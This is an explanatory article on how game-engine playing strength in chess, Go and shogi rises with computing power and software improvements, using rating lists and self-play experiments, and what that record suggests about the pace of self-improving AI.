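# Returns to computing power in chess, Go and shogi engines, and what they imply for self-improving AI

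## How game engines use computing power and how their strength is rated

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess, Go or shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Programmers have written chess engines since the 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in 2016, and by 2017 the best shogi programs were stronger than the best professionals. Throughout this period, researchers and hobbyists played engines against people and against one another, recorded the hardware and published ratings, producing decades of data on how playing strength rises with faster computers and with better programs.

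Few areas of AI have as long a record as game engines, and researchers have used that record to study how fast AI might advance once AI systems do the research. Interpreting the figures requires some knowledge of how an engine uses its computing time and of the scale used to rate its strength.

### Search and evaluation

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) divides a chess program's work into looking ahead to positions that might arise and evaluating how promising each one is. The look-ahead forms a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move leading to a new position. Programmers call each position examined a node and each move by one player a ply, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. The average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor. With a branching factor of B, a search D plies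 deep ends in B^D positions. In the paper's example, each player always has ten moves, so four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to 1,000,000. Chess and Go have larger branching factors. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) cites estimates of about 35 for chess and 250 for Go, which means four plies lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

Except in simple endings, no engine can search to the end of the game, so it stops earlier and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function. Klein's textbook version gives a pawn 100 points, a knight 310, a bishop 320, a rook 500 and a queen 900, with small adjustments for the square each piece stands on. Serious engines added terms for king safety, pawn structure and much else, but every term takes time to compute, which leaves less time for searching. Fruit, an open-source engine with a rather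 simple evaluation function, beat many more elaborate rivals because it could search deeper. Hardware also helps only as far as the program can use it. At the 1995 world computer championship, an early version of Deep Blue lost to Fritz, a program for ordinary home computers, despite having vastly more computing power.

Most chess engines use a search method called alpha-beta. It assumes that both players will choose what is best for them, so the engine works back from the bottom of the tree, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. Alpha-beta reaches the same answer as a full search while skipping branches that cannot affect it. Suppose the engine has found that one white move guarantees a score of 10. If Black has a reply to another white move that holds White to 0, the engine can skip Black's remaining replies to that move, because White already has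 a better option. In a three-ply test by Klein, this cut the number of nodes searched from 46,828 to 9,050. The reduction depends on trying good moves early. *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017) notes that, at best, the work falls from B^D to B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the search depth, which lets an engine search twice as deep in the same time. Programmers have therefore put great effort into ordering moves, storing positions that recur, and devising riskier rules for dropping unpromising lines altogether.

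Even so, each extra ply multiplies the work. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes a 1991 estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that a chess engine must be six times as fast to search one ply deeper. This is close to the theoretical figure, the square root of 35, which is about 5.9. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster adds fewer than four plies. Engines now discard far more of the tree than they did in 1991, so an extra ply should multiply the work by less than six.

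Alpha-beta search worked poorly in Go for decades, partly because of the game's branching factor and partly because nobody could write a quick evaluation function for it. Counting stones is a poor guide because the opponent may capture a whole group at once. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a different approach, which he named Monte Carlo tree search. The engine runs many simulations, or playouts, from the current position. Each playout follows moves in the tree that have done well so far or that the engine has rarely tried, then adds a new position at the edge. In the original method, it then finishes the game with fast, partly random moves. The engine credits the result to every position along the path. After thousands of playouts, the tree is deep along the good lines and shallow elsewhere, and the engine plays the move it has visited most. Such a search has no fixed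 depth, so experimenters measure it in playouts per move, which Grace considers a very good proxy for the computing power an engine uses.

Engines then began using neural networks to judge positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero learned to produce both outputs by playing against itself. The probabilities guide the tree search, and the estimate replaces the random finish, so a playout in such an engine no longer plays the game to its end. Because its network is slow to compute, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta engine. It still won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and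 no losses. Node counts are a poor way to compare how much computing different engines use, because one AlphaZero node takes far more arithmetic than one Stockfish node, and AlphaZero ran on specialised chips.

Stockfish's developers responded with a neural network small enough for alpha-beta search. The technique, NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi, where Yu Nasu devised it in 2018. It replaces the evaluation function and leaves the search unchanged. NNUE is fast because little changes from one position to the next. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a network with 41,024 inputs, nearly all of them zero, which encode where each piece stands in relation to a king. An ordinary move changes two of them. The engine therefore keeps the sums from the network's first and largest layer in memory and adjusts them, which an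 ordinary processor can do millions of times a second. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, Stockfish's announcement of August 2020, reported a gain of about 90 rating points over the handcrafted evaluation, although the prototype had searched only about half as many positions per second. The developers have since removed the handcrafted evaluation entirely, according to the Stockfish 16.1 release notes. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions.

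### The Elo scale

Those rating points are Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master who designed the system. Elo ratings turn results into a single number per player. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0.

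| Rating difference (d) | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 70 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish in chess, with 28 wins and 72 draws, which the formula converts to a lead of 100 Elo. In shogi it scored 91 points against the champion program Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, for a lead of about 400. Its lead was smaller in chess, even though it lost no games there, because most of the games were drawn. Silver and colleagues say that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess compared with shogi or Go.

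The compression should get worse as engines approach perfect play, which never worsens the theoretical result of a position. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If so, two nearly perfect engines will draw almost every game, and their ratings will be almost equal even if one has a thousand times more computing power. A rating curve that flattens at the top may therefore reflect the nature of the game rather than a limit on what computing can do.

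Elo ratings are also relative, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only if the players have met one another or share opponents. In November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3650 on a leading list of engines. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest rating any human has reached, comes from the International Chess Federation's list, so subtracting one from the other gives at best a rough idea of the gap in strength.

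Studies report the effect of computing power in different units. Some give the gain per doubling, others per tenfold increase or per ply. If every doubling within the range adds the same number of points, the conversion is simple. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so

Elo per doubling = 0.301 × Elo per tenfold increase.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or 73 and 74 points per doubling. By Levy and Newborn's figure, searching one ply deeper takes six times the computing power, or 2.58 doublings, so dividing the gain per ply by 2.58 gives the gain per doubling.

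The choice of unit can determine whether returns look constant or diminishing. If an engine gains 70 Elo points with every doubling of computing power, going from one computer to two adds 70 points, while going from 100 to 101 adds about one. Its returns are constant per doubling but fall steeply per machine. More generally, Grace notes that when progress slows on one measure, it speeds up on some other. Grace suggests that the best measure for predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate is probably the one in which we count the inputs, and Elo is not obviously that measure.

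### What games have to do with self-improving AI

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which then carry out the next round of improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and much of the debate about it is over how long it would take and how abrupt it would be.

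Nobody could observe AI improving itself when the debate began, so people looked for precedents. Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reasoned that software minds would improve as fast as their algorithms did. The history of algorithms might therefore show whether to expect smooth progress or jumps, and whether gains speed up or tail off. Games suited this purpose because their results are easy to measure. The computer scientist Edward Felten later used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. Grace cautioned that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer ones we care about, and that machines able to do research might be more productive than the people who wrote the old algorithms. The relation between research inputs and outputs is thus a better guide than past rates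 of progress.

Arguments from games to AI tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is how strength changes with computing power when the program stays fixed. The cleanest test is a self-play match, in which two copies of the same engine play each other and one gets more time. Historical records are less direct evidence. The figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power comes from programs written between 1957 and 2019, when software improved along with hardware, so some of the apparent effect of computing power may be due to better programming.

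To measure how research improves a program, experimenters hold the hardware fixed and compare old software with new. They express the gain either in Elo or in software efficiency, which is how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of play relative to an earlier one. Some researchers relate such gains to the effort behind them with a parameter r, the percentage gain in software efficiency that a one percent rise in research input eventually produces. But Grace observes that inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs. Even when one person writes an engine, it is unclear how many hours the work took and how many of the ideas came from other programmers.

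An intelligence explosion depends on better programs speeding up the research itself. Games offer the least evidence on this point, because a stronger chess engine plays better chess but does not write its successor. AlphaZero and Stockfish are partial exceptions. AlphaZero's network learned from games that its search produced, and the improved network then made the search stronger. The Stockfish developers trained Stockfish 19 on positions scored by a network from Leela, another chess engine. In both cases one program's games or scores helped make a better player, but people designed the learning methods and decided what to try next.

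## What decades of rating records show in chess and Go

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and the best Go programs gained about one stone a year for three. Grace put these rates together in 2013 from records that overlap in time and agree only roughly. For chess, L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 that the top program's rating had risen by about 40 points a year since 1960. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, has rated engines since 1984, and the top rating on its year-end lists rose fairly steadily between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. Almost all the improvement that Grace could find between 2006 and 2013 came in 2008, with the engine Rybka 3.

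In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and each stone makes up for roughly one rank. The Ing Cup, a tournament for Go programs that ran until 2000, let its winner challenge strong teenage players for prizes that rose as the handicap shrank. Programs improved by a little under a stone a year in these challenges, but progress was uneven. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change in another three. Later programs played the public on the KGS Go Server, where one of the best, Zen19, rose by close to one rank a year from 2009 to 2013. Programmers could use any hardware on the server and tended to bring bigger machines to bigger tournaments, so the gain of about a stone a year reflects improvements in both hardware and software.

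### Hardware's share of the gain

Grace thought the evidence was consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress in each game. She inferred this share rather than measuring it directly, by estimating how much faster computers would have contributed, subtracting that from the total gain, and crediting software with the rest. The result therefore depends on the estimate of how much a faster computer improves play, and for chess those estimates disagreed widely.

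The highest estimate came from Belle, a chess machine built by Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the computing-power paper). In the 1970s he played versions of Belle against one another to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra ply added about 200 points among versions rated between 1400 and 2000. If an extra ply requires six times the speed, that is 77 points per doubling of speed. Above 2000, the gain per ply shrank. Levy and Newborn nevertheless defended the figure of 200. They calculated that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for every extra ply that faster hardware made possible. Grace found this implausible because it would mean that hardware explained the whole rise and that eleven years of programming had achieved roughly nothing.

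A much lower figure comes from 2008, when the SSDF moved its tests to new computers. The new processors were twice as fast, had four times as many cores and ran a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Programs gained 120 points on average. Comparisons of Rybka versions on another list, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), suggested that each doubling of the number of processors was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. Subtracting two doublings and the 64-bit gain leaves at most 30 points for the doubled speed, compared with the folklore figure of 60 on computer chess forums.

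In experiments with Go programs, doubling the computing power added around 100 rating points for programs of middling strength and less for stronger ones. Neighbouring ranks are one stone, or 100 points, apart on the European Go Federation's scale, so doubling computing power every two years would have added about half a stone a year.

Grace called these estimates very noisy. AI Impacts, a research group she co-founded, repeats them in *Trends in algorithmic progress* with "low confidence". Across all six fields in her report, gains from software were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would put hardware's share of the total between one half and two thirds.

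### Ratings plotted against computing power

Thompson and colleagues instead collected the computing power of individual programs, measured in positions examined per second, and fitted a line. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which played on an IBM mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. For the years up to 2006, they used games against people, gathered from chess associations, books, research papers and hobbyists' databases. For later years they used the World Computer Chess Championship, because programs had become too strong for human opponents.

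For Go, they measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second. They left out programs from before 1990 because the hardware is poorly documented. They used tournament reports and Nick Wedd's database of matches, and wrote to developers and players to fill the gaps. They inferred each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted the rank into Elo.

| | Chess | Go |
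|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of that figure | 16 | 24 |
| Elo per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| R² | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
| Growth in rating per year, in Elo | 38 | 84 |

R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the fitted line accounts for. In chess the line is

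rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second),

which gives a program that examines a million positions a second a rating of 2530 and one that examines ten million a rating of 2772. For comparison, Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the colloquial threshold for a master at 2200 and the standard for a grandmaster at 2500, so a tenfold increase in computing power covers most of the distance between them.

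IBM's engineers used a similar figure to work out how much hardware Deep Blue would need to beat Kasparov. They counted on 200 rating points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Regan explains that builders of chess machines needed such forecasts because they had few chances to play the best humans.

The agreement between the two games is less informative than it looks, because Go programs lie much further from the trend line than chess programs do and the two studies measure computing power differently. Counting positions per second also understates the computing power of engines such as AlphaZero, which do far more arithmetic on each position.

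### Why "88%" and "about half" can both be right

Thompson and colleagues write that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance, whereas Grace estimates its share at about half. The 88% comes from a regression with computing power as the only explanatory variable, so it also includes the effect of software that improved alongside the hardware. The two figures therefore don't necessarily conflict.

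Suppose that the base-10 logarithm of computing power rises by g each year, that each tenfold increase adds b points to an unchanged program, and that better software adds s points a year. The rating then rises by bg + s points a year, and a line fitted to rating against the logarithm of computing power has

slope = (bg + s) / g = b + s/g.

In chess, growth of 38% a year makes g equal to 0.14. If hardware produced all of the rating gains, b is 242 and s is zero. If it produced half, b is 121 and s is 17. In both cases the slope is 242 and every program would fall exactly on the line, with an R² of 1. A high R² therefore shows that ratings rose in step with computing power, but not how far they would have risen if hardware had not improved. Thompson and colleagues allow for this in their conclusion, where the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed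 to exploit it.

For the same reason, a straight line of ratings against the logarithm of computing power does not prove that a fixed program has constant returns. Suppose the first tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points by itself while software adds 42 over the same years, and the last adds only 50 while software adds 192. The combined gain is 242 points each time, so the line stays straight even though returns to computing power have fallen by three quarters. Only experiments with an unchanged program can distinguish constant returns from falling ones.

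Percentage changes in Elo ratings are a poor measure of returns, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Thompson and colleagues also fitted the logarithm of the rating and obtained an exponent of 0.05 in both games, meaning that ten times the computing power raises the Elo number by about 12%. They take such small exponents as a sign of strongly diminishing returns. But if a federation added 1000 points to every player's rating, the exponent would fall even though no expected score would change.

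Their growth rates are useful for another purpose, which is to see how uncertain Grace's "half" is. At 38% a year, computing power in chess doubled about every 26 months while ratings rose 38 points a year. The available estimates of what a doubling is worth then imply very different shares for hardware:

| Basis of the estimate | Elo per doubling | Elo per year from hardware | Hardware's share |
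|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 200 points per ply | 77 | 36 | 95% |
| Deep Blue team's plan; forum folklore | 60 | 28 | 74% |
| SSDF's new computers in 2008 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 37% |

The Belle figure comes from programs far weaker than those of later decades, so it probably overstates hardware's share for the whole period. One half is a reasonable estimate of that share from the table, but so are one third and two thirds.

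One way to remove a shared trend is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether programs with a larger increase in computing power over their predecessors also had a larger increase in rating. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the chess estimate fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, with an R² of 0.03. The new estimate has a standard error of 55, so it is compatible with either no effect or the Deep Blue team's figure of 200. The Go estimate fell only to 209, with an R² of 0.24.

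The chess result deserves little weight. Its typical error is nearly 1,800 rating points, and it uses 82 changes although the main regression has only 31 observations. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is also harsh, because it counts only immediate gains from faster hardware, and programmers may need time to use it well. The Go result is more reliable, but it cannot fully separate hardware from software either, since a well-funded team may bring more of both. AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs and was also a new kind of program.

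Thompson and colleagues argue for cause and effect mainly from other evidence: engineers' experiments with longer running times and the large sums owners paid for faster machines. They acknowledge that the argument from experiments may be weaker for chess after 1997. Spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so builders may have taken less care to prove that extra computing power improved play.

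### Faults in the rating lists

Much of this record comes from lists that enthusiasts maintain to rank current engines. The ratings are less suited to comparing engines across decades, partly because the testers changed their computers. Sandin and Haworth (2019), in *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07*, describe six generations of PC, from a 90 MHz Pentium with one core to a 3.6 GHz Ryzen with eight, a fortyfold increase in clock speed alone. The SSDF's curve of top ratings at each year's end therefore reflects both new programs and new machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats that curve as a straight line from 1984 to 2018 and attributes its one notable jump, in 2008, partly to the change of hardware.

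CCRL and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) are newer, both dating from 2005. CCRL's testers own different computers, so they adjust the thinking time to match a reference processor, currently an Intel i7-4770K. When the top rating on such a list rises, most of the gain comes from software, as long as the engines compared run on the same number of cores. A 50-point rise on CCRL therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 50-point rise on the SSDF list.

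List-keepers have also shifted the whole rating scale. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, to bring the machines into line with human ratings. Another reduction of 100 points followed in 2000. At 50 points a year, these reductions equal more than five years of progress, and comparing ratings from before and after without correcting for them understates improvement by that much. On CEGT, all the top engines lost around 200 points at the same time in early 2012, although the programs were no weaker than before. Grace interpreted this as a change of method.

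Elo ratings are relative, so only games against people can tie a list of machines to the human scale. People and machines now seldom play each other under serious conditions. According to the SSDF's *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*, the association's testers set the list's overall level using several hundred games against people in serious tournaments. Those games tied the list only to Swedish ratings, which the association put about 150 points below American ones.

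Without such games, the gaps between engines' ratings can drift, as well as their overall level. Tomic argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (2000) that the SSDF rated top programs too high and bottom programs too low by human standards, because programs with the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, played only one another. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman complained of the opposite problem in a 2023 forum discussion, *CCRL question re bayeselo*, where he blamed decade-old settings in CCRL's rating software for compressing its ratings compared with CEGT's. A year earlier, in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, he had come across an engine called Safrad with a rating of 1009 on CCRL's blitz list and a stated rating of 2050 on the online chess site Lichess.

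This matters for the chess regression because Thompson and colleagues joined ratings earned against humans to ratings earned against machines at 2006. Their line is too steep at the top if machine-only play stretches the rating scale, and too shallow there if it compresses the scale.

A program's rating can change even when the program doesn't. In August 2025 Yves De Billoëz, an engine author, wrote in a CCRL discussion that his program was losing about five points every few months, though the version had stayed the same. He compared the list with the one from January and found that engines below 1600 had mostly fallen, engines around 2700 had mostly risen, and those above had slipped a little. He could find no consistent explanation. A few points matter little for ranking current engines, but they add up in a record that spans decades.

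### The strongest engines in 2025 and 2026

Ratings rose again after the flat years at the end of Grace's data. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported that by May 2023 the Leela engine had become the first program to pass 3600 on that list, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. By 2026 several engines were close to one another at the top. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated Reckless 0.9.0 at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces. The two are tied within their margins of error of eight and nine points. Torch v4 followed at 4081 and Leela at 4080.

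Stockfish 18 was rated only 3829 on CCRL's list for Chess324, another variant with rearranged pieces, so ratings above 4000 do not mean that engines had suddenly gained hundreds of points. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, topped CCRL's (2026) list for ordinary blitz chess in May at 3792. On CEGT's list for slower games (Werner, 2026), Reckless 0.9.0 was in fourth place at 3612 and Ginkgo 5.40 in 56th place at 3551. This 61-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 59% for Reckless against Ginkgo.

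Stockfish's developers avoid some of these problems by playing each release directly against an earlier one. They report the following gains:

| Release | Date | Compared with | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | Stockfish 15 | up to 50 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Stockfish 16 | up to 46 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | Stockfish 17 | up to 20 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 |
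| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | up to 44 |

The four major releases add up to 186 points since Stockfish 15 came out in April 2022, or about 42 a year. That is close to the historical rate of 50 a year, but the historical rate included the effect of faster computers, while the recent gain comes from the software, including its neural networks. The comparison somewhat overstates recent progress, because the "up to" figures come from the most favourable test and an engine's lead over its own previous version often shrinks against other opponents.

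Outside ratings agree reasonably well with the developers' own figures. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 4081 on the Fischer random list of CCRL (2025) in December 2025, and Stockfish 18 entered the CCRL (2026) list at 4103 in February 2026. The 22-point difference is close to the 26 points that the developers' figures imply, although each rating has a margin of error of ten points or more.

According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, users who upgraded from Stockfish 14, released in 2021, could analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. Three years of software development had therefore given about the same speedup as 2.6 doublings in hardware speed.

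## Chess engines playing themselves with more search time

Self-play matches measure how much extra computing strengthens an unchanged program, which rating lists cannot do. Experimenters play a program against a copy of itself and give one side a deeper search, more time or more processors. The earliest matches seemed to show that each additional ply added as much strength as the one before. Later matches, with far more games and much deeper searches, show that the gain per ply shrinks as the search deepens.

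### From Belle to Fritz, one ply at a time

Ken Thompson started the method with his chess machine Belle. In his first experiment, versions searching three to eight plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored four points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored five and a half against the five-ply version. In a second experiment, with Joe Condon, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other. The rating gain averaged 246 points per ply in the first experiment and 217 in the second, somewhat above the round figure of 200 that Levy and Newborn later defended. In the second experiment, the gain per ply shrank once ratings passed about 2000.

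Other programmers repeated the test over the next 14 years. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results:

| Year | Program | Games per match | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling of time |
| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 16 | 232 per ply |
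| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | about 200 per ply |

Some of these series hinted at a decline and others did not. Zugzwang's gains held up through nine doublings, and The Turk's deeper versions scored better and better from six plies onwards. This was puzzling because the same kind of experiment in checkers and Othello had produced falling gains. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that the effect stayed hidden because programs searching nine plies or fewer made enough errors for slightly deeper programs to keep exploiting them.

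Heinz thought there was no puzzle to explain, because the matches were too short to show anything. The standard error of a match score w over n games is at most

s = √(w(1 − w)/n),

and the true score lies within about two standard errors of the observed one 95% of the time. If the deeper version scores 75% over 20 games, s is almost 10 percentage points, so the true score could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. In Elo, that is a lead of between about 40 and 480 points. A fall from 200 points per ply to 100 would be invisible. In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (2000), Heinz applied this arithmetic to the published matches in all three games and found that none of them had demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence, including the checkers and Othello matches that were supposed to contrast with chess. He estimated that it would take about 400 games per version to detect the effect and at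 least 1,000 to measure it.

He then ran the longer matches himself, with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Seven matches set each depth from six to twelve plies against the depth one ply lower. Fritz chose its openings at random from a wide, balanced book and played each one twice with colours reversed. In a calibration match between two identical eight-ply copies, White scored 51.4%, so neither the book nor the first move was likely to distort the results much. The first report had only 1,050 games in the three deepest matches. Heinz later brought all seven up to 3,000, and Haworth (2003), in *Self-Play*, published the completed series:

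| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins per loss | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 5.6 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 4.4 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 4.3 | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 4.2 | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 3.2 | 92 |
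| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 3.0 | 84 |

The twelfth ply was worth about half as much as the sixth. Heinz claimed 95% confidence that the gains at nine to twelve plies were smaller than those at six to eight, but thought his data could not exclude a constant gain within each range. Haworth showed that this was too cautious. Heinz had checked whether the matches' margins of error overlapped. But the matches were independent, so their errors would partly cancel, and the margin on the difference between two matches is smaller than the sum of their margins. Heinz had also treated every draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates how much a match with many draws can vary by luck. With both corrections, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the gain fell from six plies to eight, from eight to ten and from ten to twelve.

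The seventh ply was worth slightly more than the sixth, and Haworth wondered whether returns might increase at shallow depths before falling. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A ply in Fritz also differs from a ply in Belle, because Fritz's nominal depth limits only the main search, and the program follows some lines further and cuts others short. Heinz pointed out that this ambiguity affects most "fixed depth" experiments. The drop from Belle's 217 points to Fritz's 84 therefore cannot be used to measure diminishing returns, though the fall within the Fritz series can.

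### How often a deeper search changes the move

Playing thousands of games took a lot of computing time in the 1990s, so some researchers tried a test that needed less. They had a program search a set of positions to increasing depths and counted how often an extra ply produced a new best move. An extra ply that seldom changes the move can seldom change the result of the game.

Hyatt and Newborn (1997) ran Crafty, Robert Hyatt's program, on 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. The rate of new best moves stayed around 15% to 17% from the ninth ply to the fourteenth, and they concluded that deeper searches would continue to bring significant improvement. Heinz got a similar result with his program DarkThought and later extended the experiment to 16 plies, where about 15% of searches still ended with a new best move. He also reports in *Experimental Results* that Hyatt and Newborn's published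 numbers did not match the ones he recomputed from their original result file, although his own repetition supported their main finding.

Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to a search depth of 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and faster in positions close to the end of the game. Guid and Bratko (2007) tested Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games. How quickly returns diminished depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function and on whether one side already stood better, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the number of pieces left. A single curve is therefore unlikely to describe all chess engines, since the curve changes with the evaluation function.

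Unlike matches, these experiments do not measure how much a new best move improves play. The new move may be much better than the old one, or the two may be equally good and swap places as the search deepens. Between eight and twelve plies, Fritz's gain per ply fell from 137 points to 84, while Crafty and DarkThought found new moves at an almost constant rate over much the same depths. This is consistent with the later changes of move mattering less, but the comparison is only suggestive because the programs differ.

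### Doubling the time

Most recent experiments double the computing power instead of adding a ply, which makes their results easier to compare with hardware trends. The longest series comes from a 2013 test of Houdini 3, then one of the leading engines. Each copy could examine a fixed number of positions per move, with the lowest limit set at 2,000 and the highest at about four million.

fastgm (2016), in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, published a similar series for Komodo 9.3. The fastest copy had ten seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the slowest had 256 times as much. That is a range from 0.2 to 50 seconds per move on average. Every match had 3,000 games, and the last one alone took about 240 days of processor time. Four years later fastgm (2020), in *Elo gain by core doubling*, kept the time fixed at the ten-second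 setting and doubled the number of threads, the parts of a search that a processor runs side by side.

| Doubling | Houdini 3, nodes | Komodo 9.3, time | Komodo 14, threads | Stockfish 11, threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 303 | 144 | 78 | 91 |
| 2nd | 280 | 133 | 74 | 81 |
| 3rd | 237 | 112 | 59 | 66 |
| 4th | 208 | 101 | 43 | 49 |
| 5th | 179 | 93 | 25 | 46 |
| 6th | 156 | 73 | 33 | 47 |
| 7th | 136 | 59 | 4 | 14 |
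| 8th | 134 | 51 | | |
| 9th | 115 | | | |
| 10th | 93 | | | |
| 11th | 79 | | | |

All four columns fall, and the two that vary nodes or time fall without reversal. The thread tests are less regular because doubling the threads does not always double the speed. In the match of 32 threads against 16, the faster copy examined only about 1.7 times as many positions per second, which probably explains why Komodo gained less there than at the next doubling. The last step, to 128 threads, raised speed by only half because the machine had 64 cores and the threads had to share them in pairs.

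The Stockfish developers compared doubling the thinking time with doubling the number of threads, using an older version of their engine. Increasing the thinking time eightfold from 60 seconds a game added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Using eight threads instead of one at 60 seconds a game added 179 points, or 60 per doubling. At ten seconds a game, the eight threads added 327 points. As in the table, the engine gained more from the same additional hardware when it had less time.

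One might suspect that later doublings gain less because each of them buys less extra depth. The Komodo data rule this out. In all eight matches the copy with twice the time searched about two plies deeper than its opponent, from 17.4 plies against 15.4 in the first match to 29.9 against 28.0 in the last. What fell was the value of a ply, from about 73 points to 27. (That is far more depth per doubling than engines gained in 1991, because modern ones skip most of the tree.)

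The familiar rules of thumb, such as 50, 70 or 100 points per doubling, each describe one stretch of this curve. Kaufman proposed another in November 2025, in a TalkChess discussion. Since equal steps in Elo multiply the ratio of the two players' scores, he suspected that strength measured by that ratio is close to proportional to computing speed. If doubling the speed doubled the ratio, it would add

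400 × log₁₀(2) = 120 points.

Houdini 3 passed through that value at around the ninth doubling, and Komodo 9.3 between the second and the third. So returns in these tests diminish even on a logarithmic scale of computing power, and measuring them in score ratios instead of Elo does not make them constant.

John Kominek (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, replied to Kaufman with measurements of his own. He ran node doublings for five versions of Stockfish and described the result as a distorted S-curve, with a steep middle and a flat top. The early experimenters, on his account, worked with searches of eight or nine plies and happened to be measuring the nearly straight part. The steepest doubling he found for each version was:

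| Version | Largest gain from one doubling, in Elo |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.31 | 100 |
| Stockfish 2.11 | 119 |
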